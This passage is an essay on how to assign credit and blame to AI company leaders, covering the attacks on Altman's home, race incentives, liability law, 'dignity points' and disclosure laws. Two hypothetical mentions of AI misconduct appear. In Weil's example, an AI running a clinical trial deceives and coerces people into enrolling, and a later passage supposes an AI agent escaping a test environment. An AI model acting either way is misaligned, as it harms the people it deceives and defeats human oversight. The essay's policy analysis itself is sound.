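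Sam Altman's home came under gunfire within three days of the first attack on it. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that experts compared the violence with that of the Industrial Revolution, when workers who feared for their livelihoods smashed machines and, in 1812, murdered a Yorkshire mill owner. The man accused of the first attack on Altman's home seems to have feared human extinction rather than unemployment.

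Hours after the first attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would discourage another attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked people to calm their language and tactics. According to The Decoder, he also admitted past mistakes in the post and compared the industry's struggles for power to the Ring of Power in *The Lord of the Rings*.

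Altman also suggested that the press had played a part. A few days earlier, The New Yorker had published a long article about him, in which someone described him as "unconstrained by truth". Altman called the article incendiary and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". Mother Jones (2026) called his suggestion about the press unsubstantiated.

The known facts about the suspect mostly count against Altman's theory. The campaign group PauseAI said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. He had apparently been worried about AI long before the article appeared, though the article could still have affected when he acted or whom he targeted.

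If frightening words did contribute to the attack on Altman's family, they could include warnings from AI leaders, such as Altman's own in 2015. His warning does not make him responsible for the attack, and by the same reasoning a journalist who reports accurately on a powerful man is not responsible either.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Many critics doubt that AI leaders mean what they say about danger. However, Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. He thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

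The share sale is weak evidence by itself. Delaying it would not make any AI system safer, and Amodei could spend some of the money on safety. But the sale gives him thousands of new shareholders who will want Anthropic to grow, so his moral concern and financial interest may conflict more often.

Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals for regulation would all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei could revise them whenever they got in the company's way. One proposal would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there because the law requires it. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

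This objection is strong against voluntary evaluators but weaker against Amodei's later request that Congress make rules for every frontier company, since he could not revise a law by himself. Since Karpf wrote, Anthropic has also announced its six-week delay. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be good, but lawmakers should not let Anthropic choose the details.

Other critics think the warnings are just marketing. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes several versions of this charge. In one, companies warn of extinction to suggest that a product powerful enough to kill everyone must also be good for business. In another, the warnings distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. In the most popular, the companies want rules so strict that only a few large firms could obey them.

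Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. Some people have also given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Alexander adds that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

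These examples are good evidence that the warnings could be true, but weaker evidence of why companies repeat them. A warning can be both true and good for sales, as when a shopkeeper tells customers that a knife is extremely sharp.

Alexander's evidence about the leaders' earlier views is more relevant. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money and win.

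Amodei's concern was almost certainly sincere when he first expressed it in 2013, since nobody would invent a fear to raise the value of shares in a company that was not founded until 2021. It would be surprising if he had stopped believing it just as AI became more powerful. Alexander also thinks that faking concern to raise a company's value would be "incredibly dumb", and frightening the public is a strange way to sell a product.

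An AI company's call for restraint could be good for business as well as sincere, particularly if the company never has to pause for long. In an August poll, 55% of Americans said that a pause in AI development would make them trust AI models more (Just Capital, 2026). People who used AI every day were the most likely to say that it would increase their trust *a lot*.

### Warning of danger while racing

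Another common complaint accepts that the leaders are sincere. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticises an essay that Amodei published in January 2026. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei set out the dangers and then essentially reaffirmed his commitment to racing, because others would go ahead regardless. Amodei has since called for a slower pace, so the complaint applies less to him now.

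People can consistently want a rule and still choose not to follow it alone. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in the 1970s that many ice hockey players went without helmets even though they would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. A player who wore a helmet when others didn't was at a slight disadvantage. But a player without a helmet mostly endangers himself, while an AI leader who keeps racing endangers everyone, so the leader needs a much better reason than the fear of falling behind.

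Umoh raises a similar doubt about people who leave. The economist Albert Hirschman described how people who think an institution is going wrong can either leave it ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Umoh argues that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell a principled protest from an attempt to excuse themselves. This applies to Jacob Coxon, who spent three years making models more capable, and more strongly to chief executives who have done so for a decade.

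The charges of hypocrisy and marketing can't both be entirely right about the same person. If Amodei doesn't believe his warnings, he is dishonest but hasn't knowingly risked everyone's lives. If he does believe them, he is honest about the danger but has helped to increase it anyway. Alexander's evidence supports Amodei's honesty, but it also counts against him, because it shows that by 2017 Amodei had foreseen the kind of race he later joined.

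### Who becomes famous

Fame seems to be a poor guide to who changed the pace of AI. All eight people on Time's cover led a company or laboratory. None of them was among the eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Few people outside the field have heard of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The Nobel committees do honour researchers, but they can divide a prize among at most three people.

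A popular product makes its builders famous more reliably than influence does. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of Claude. This fits the April figures, in which 31% were unfamiliar with Altman and 50% with Amodei. But GPT-3, which the public barely noticed, may have sped up AI more than ChatGPT did, and Amodei contributed a lot to it.

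Whoever comes second usually gets much less attention, even if the gap was tiny. Alexander Graham Bell is famous, but few people remember Elisha Gray, his rival over the telephone. Amodei probably lost some fame as well as revenue because Anthropic decided not to launch Claude before ChatGPT.

People who make AI safer are unlikely to become famous, because the public doesn't see the harms they prevent. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made chatbots useful and has spent years on safety, but pollsters ask about Zuckerberg and Musk instead.

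The same habit concentrates blame on a few people. Thousands of people built OpenAI's models, but the man accused of the attack in April allegedly sought out one of them. If AI goes well, the public will probably thank the people it already knows, and may credit them for work that others did.

### Would a wiser future judge them at all?

In online discussions of AI safety, people sometimes wonder what those who live after superintelligence will think of today's builders. One view is that they won't judge the builders morally at all. If people become superintelligent themselves, they will know exactly who helped bring about the good future and who nearly prevented it, but they may no more praise or blame those people than we praise or blame our four-legged ancestors. On this view, only people who stayed at a human level of intelligence might still have moral feelings about the past.

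The comparison with animals is not very convincing. We don't blame our distant ancestors, because they could not think about right and wrong, but AI leaders can, and they have left emails and essays explaining their reasons. An adult understands much more than a ten-year-old but can still think the child was unkind, while allowing for what a child could be expected to know.

Greater intelligence might make the verdicts fairer without ending them. Wiser judges could work out how large the risk was and what each person could have done about it. They might also find that the most important acts came after December 2026.

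## Which way of giving credit would lead AI leaders to act well?

Praise and blame also affect what people do next. A leader who is deciding whether to train a more dangerous model can see how the public has treated others who made similar choices. If the public thanks everyone whose gamble succeeded, it gives the next leader a reason to gamble.

### When a bad gamble pays

Suppose a gamble has a chance *p* of failing. The leader expects a reward *R* if it succeeds, such as fame, gratitude and money, and blame *B* if it fails, measured on the same scale. The leader gains from the gamble whenever:

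(1 − *p*)*R* > *pB*

Equivalently, the leader gains from the gamble if *p* is below *R* / (*R* + *B*). If the blame would be nine times the reward, the leader gains from any gamble with less than a 10% chance of failure. If the two are equal, the limit is 50%. If failure would leave nobody alive to blame the leader, *B* is zero and the leader gains at any *p* below 1.

What everyone else stands to lose doesn't appear in this formula. Imagine an AI system that would save 100 million lives if it worked, but has a 5% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people. The leader values success at 100 points:

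| | If it works (95%) | If it fails (5%) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 million lives saved | 8.3 billion lives lost | 320 million lives lost |
| The leader, if nobody is left to blame them | +100 | 0 | +95 |
| The leader, if survivors impose blame worth 1,000 points | +100 | −1,000 | +45 |

The leader would lose by going ahead only if the blame took away more than 1,900 points, or 19 times the reward. Even if many people survived, they could take only the leader's money, freedom and reputation.

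The leader would also die in an extinction. If they value their own life at 500 points, their average gain falls from 95 to 70. But fear of death restrains a leader only if holding back would make them safer. If a rival is about to build an equally dangerous system, the leader faces about the same danger either way, and the reward may decide whether they go ahead.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to personal risk in a race. In each round, pairs of participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Raising that maximum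 from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. The other player's choices did seem to matter, as people were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their rival had done so.

The finding about rivals came from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and the players risked only their own winnings. Still, the finding suggests that threatening each leader with a larger penalty may achieve little while their rivals are hurrying.

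The average gain also changes if people blame a leader for a reckless gamble that *succeeds*. If this blame is *D*, and extinction would leave nobody to blame the leader, the average gain becomes (1 − *p*)(*R* − *D*), which is negative whenever *D* is larger than *R*. So only blame that the leader expects to face after winning can deter a gamble with extinction. Leaders have little reason to expect such blame at present, because people tend to judge someone less harshly when their gamble succeeds.

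### Negligence and dynamite

Courts have long had to choose between judging conduct and judging results. Under negligence law, people must pay for harm if they failed to take reasonable care, given what they knew or should have known. This standard resembles judging an AI leader by the evidence available at the time.

Strict liability is closer to judging by results, because people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand and someone whose dynamite blasting hits you with rubble. He thinks developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

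Negligence law does little to discourage companies from building AI too quickly. To win, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, not building the system does not count as such a precaution under current American law. A company could therefore test a model as thoroughly as a court would expect and never have to defend its decision to build the model so soon.

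Strict liability avoids this problem, because the company pays whether or not anyone can find a mistake. It then has to decide for itself whether the system is worth the danger. But no company can pay more than it has, and it would pay nothing if the harm were human extinction. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn $50 billion from a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to lose only $10 billion, 1% of everything it owns. It therefore goes ahead, even though society loses on average unless the system has large benefits for other people.

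Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make rival companies cover any damages that the company at fault can't pay. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, based on measures such as their computing power and AI revenue. This could give companies a reason to object when a rival is careless. But it would do nothing about extinction, and Weil says that under a similar idea, sharing liability would raise the most that could be paid by less than ten times.

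Strict liability can also deter too much. If an AI system cured a disease, patients would get most of the benefit and the company would get only its profits. A company that had to pay for every harm might then refuse a gamble that would be good for people overall.

### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm related to that risk, the victims would receive punitive damages on top of compensation. The total punitive damages would equal the harm the catastrophe would have done, multiplied by the chance of it that the company had created.

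His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developers were lucky that the system's faults came to light in a way people could survive. If building and using it had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the company would owe a millionth of the value of everything extinction would destroy. Counting only people now alive, at $10 million a life (close to the figure American agencies use), that is $83 billion.

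Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the amount that each victim would receive:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could be compensated for, *C*ₚ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm the system could be expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely the victim's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk, compared with the average injury. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected harm would also halve the chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut that chance by only 10%.

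Suppose *N* is $83 billion, *C*ₜ is $1 billion and a patient wins $1 million in compensation. The punitive damages are $83 million if the patient's injury is as closely tied to the catastrophic risk as the average injury, and about $17 million if it is a fifth as closely tied.

A company might try to avoid punitive damages by preventing the small harms that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula partly guards against this, because if the company halves *C*ₜ and leaves *N* unchanged, each remaining victim's punitive damages double and the company still expects to pay $83 billion. The company avoids paying only if it prevents every harm that could lead to a lawsuit, in which case its systems could still kill everyone, with no smaller harms beforehand as a warning.

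The proposal also works badly if warnings are rare. Suppose there was only a 1 in 20 chance that the system would cause any lawsuits before a catastrophe. For the company to expect to pay $83 billion, it would have to pay $1.66 trillion if people did sue. Few companies could pay that much, so the original problem returns. Weil accepts that his plan would be too weak if AI leaders expected few warnings. He would also make companies buy liability insurance before training or releasing advanced systems, so they would have to persuade an insurer too. That would help if the insurer was more worried than the company, but not if it also expected no claims.

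Estimating *N* is another difficulty, because Weil's plan needs an unusually precise estimate of the risk. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 100,000, the bill under his formula is either $83 billion or $830 billion. Weil replies, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody states it. That is true, but a regulator can order a company to add a safeguard based on a rough estimate.

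American courts can't easily adopt the plan by themselves. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on harm that did not happen. Weil therefore thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. A legislature could also announce the rule before the first case, whereas a court has to wait for someone to sue. This is an advantage because a penalty deters only people who know about it when they decide.

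Weil's plan combines the two ways of judging. The company pays if the result is bad, but how much it pays depends on the evidence available at the time. The jury would estimate *N* from what the company knew or should have known when it built or released the system, and would not raise the estimate just because something had gone wrong. The public could use the same method without a court. After a minor incident, people could ask how much danger the company had accepted and blame its leaders for all that danger, not just for the damage done.

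Even so, the plan leaves out much of what speeds up AI. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil writes that the law could not properly hold a company responsible for harm done by rivals who hurried to catch up. This effect on rivals may be a large part of how a leading company speeds up AI, so regulation or public opinion would have to deal with it.

### Scoring people in bits

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a measure that does not depend on the result. He had come to think that humanity would almost certainly lose control of AI and die. He proposed that people judge their efforts by how far they shifted humanity's log odds of survival, and called the units "dignity points". He published this on 1 April and joked about it, but he meant the scoring seriously.

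The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. If somebody raises the chance from 50% to 60%, the odds go from 1 to 1.5. The score is the logarithm of that ratio, and with base 2 it comes out in bits:

log₂(1.5 / 1) ≈ 0.58 bits

The person keeps this score whether or not humanity survives. Someone who lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 50% scores −0.58 bits, and raising it back to 60% scores +0.58, so a leader who creates a danger and later removes it ends up with zero.

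One bit doubles the odds of survival, which raises a 1% chance to about 2%, a 50% chance to 67% and a 90% chance to 95%. An optimist and a pessimist about humanity's survival could therefore agree on how much a safety technique had helped. But one bit saves about 17 times as many expected lives when the chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 1%.

The score also has to be fixed at the time of the decision. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of survival, and a research project is equally likely to raise it to 21% or lower it to 1%. The average chance is 11%, so the project is worth doing and scores about 0.15 bits. If people wait to score it until they know the result, the researchers get 1.3 bits for success and −3.5 for failure, an average of −1.1. Researchers who wanted a high score would refuse the project, even though it would raise humanity's chance of survival on average.

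The most serious objection is that nobody can measure the score. Anthropic scored 0.5 bits if it raised humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 85%, and −0.4 bits if it lowered the chance to 75%. People who disagree about whether Anthropic has made the world safer will disagree about its score for the same reasons, and no outcome will settle the argument.

Leaders could also cheat by comparing themselves with an imaginary, wildly reckless rival, or by counting the danger they removed but not the danger they added. And since the score covers only survival, it leaves out the benefit of curing diseases and whether anyone agreed to the risk.

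Jeffrey Ladish raised a more practical problem in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He found the idea of "dying with dignity" depressing and doubted that it would help him maximise the log odds, even if that is the right goal. He objected more to the name and the mood than to the arithmetic, but a way of giving credit is meant to help people act well, and it fails if it discourages them.

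The score has one useful lesson even for people who will never calculate it, which is that a leader's contribution to safety is complete once they have acted. Others can start judging it then if they have good evidence.

### Records that later judges could trust

The most useful evidence would be a leader's own estimates of the risk, dated before each decision. Nobody can check a single estimate of the chance of extinction, but a company could also estimate the chance of smaller events. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance each year that an AI agent will escape from a test environment, and this happens in two of the next three years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of that would have been only about 1 in 3,400, so people would have good reason to doubt the company's estimates of larger dangers.

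Records of internal dissent would show what leaders had heard and which safer options they turned down. The public has seen OpenAI's early emails only because of a lawsuit. Preserving every serious objection together with the reply would be fairer, since some objections are wrong and a leader may have had a good answer.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Later readers can use it to find the step in the argument that failed, or to see that the system stayed safe for reasons its builders hadn't thought of. Companies write their own safety cases, so outside auditors need to check them and be free to publish what they find.

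Some new laws require part of this. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the rules in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains the Illinois law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the bills before Congress.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
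| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

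The MONITOR Act would probably lead companies to write something like a safety case, because they would have to persuade the government to approve each model. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to other people, which is close to the strict liability that Weil wants.

The penalties are small: New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies subject to the law's main duties, those with revenue above $500 million a year. The records may influence leaders more than the fines. But as those sources describe them, none of these measures requires a company to write down how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, or to keep its employees' objections.

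If people use such records only to assign blame, companies will write less down, because a leader who honestly recorded a 10% risk would look worse than one who never made an estimate. Weil's standard helps because it covers what a company *should* have known as well as what it knew, so a leader would not benefit from avoiding an estimate.

### Who wants the credit

Credit also affects who wants to run an AI company. Suppose three possible founders each count disgrace as a loss of 100 points, but value being remembered as humanity's benefactor at 5, 25 and 100 points. The formula for when a gamble is worth taking implies that the first would accept a risk of failure of up to about 5%, the second 20% and the third 50%. The person who most wants glory is the most willing to gamble for it, and promising more glory makes all three less careful.

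Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argues in *Managing risks while trying to do good* that almost everyone wants status, including people who sincerely want to help others. He points out that we often give people status merely for trying to do good, before anyone has seen all the consequences. This is a problem for any plan to praise leaders early, because a leader can easily give a moving speech about safety and may not look hard for flaws in a plan that others already admire.

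A related dispute concerns "heroic responsibility", Yudkowsky's term for making sure that something important gets done, no matter whose job it is. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that villains do this too. A James Bond villain who builds a volcano lair to overthrow the world order has also taken on an enormous task without waiting for permission. Several people who started AI companies to save the world from their rivals might say that they were taking heroic responsibility, and the result was a race that each of them had wanted to prevent.

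In the discussion of *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, one person replies that people have probably done much more harm by taking too little responsibility, for example by ignoring poverty and climate change, than by taking too much. That is plausible for problems where well-meant efforts rarely make things much worse. The argument is weaker when applied to building superintelligence, because one overconfident person could do more harm than thousands of careful people could undo.

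If nobody got any credit, however, leaders would still have money and power to gain. People who cared about the public's good opinion would have less reason to slow down, publish bad news or run an AI company at all, leaving those who had never cared about it. Blaming every company equally would cause the same problem, since a careful company would gain nothing by being careful. Dai raised the opposite concern in a comment about OpenAI, asking what other companies would learn if the public treated Sam Altman as an ordinary, acceptable businessman.

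It therefore seems better to credit acts that a leader who mainly wanted power would not want to copy. Examples include letting auditors publish their findings without the company's approval and supporting a law that lets a regulator stop the company's training runs. A leader who wanted power could still do these things for show, but would have less power afterwards.
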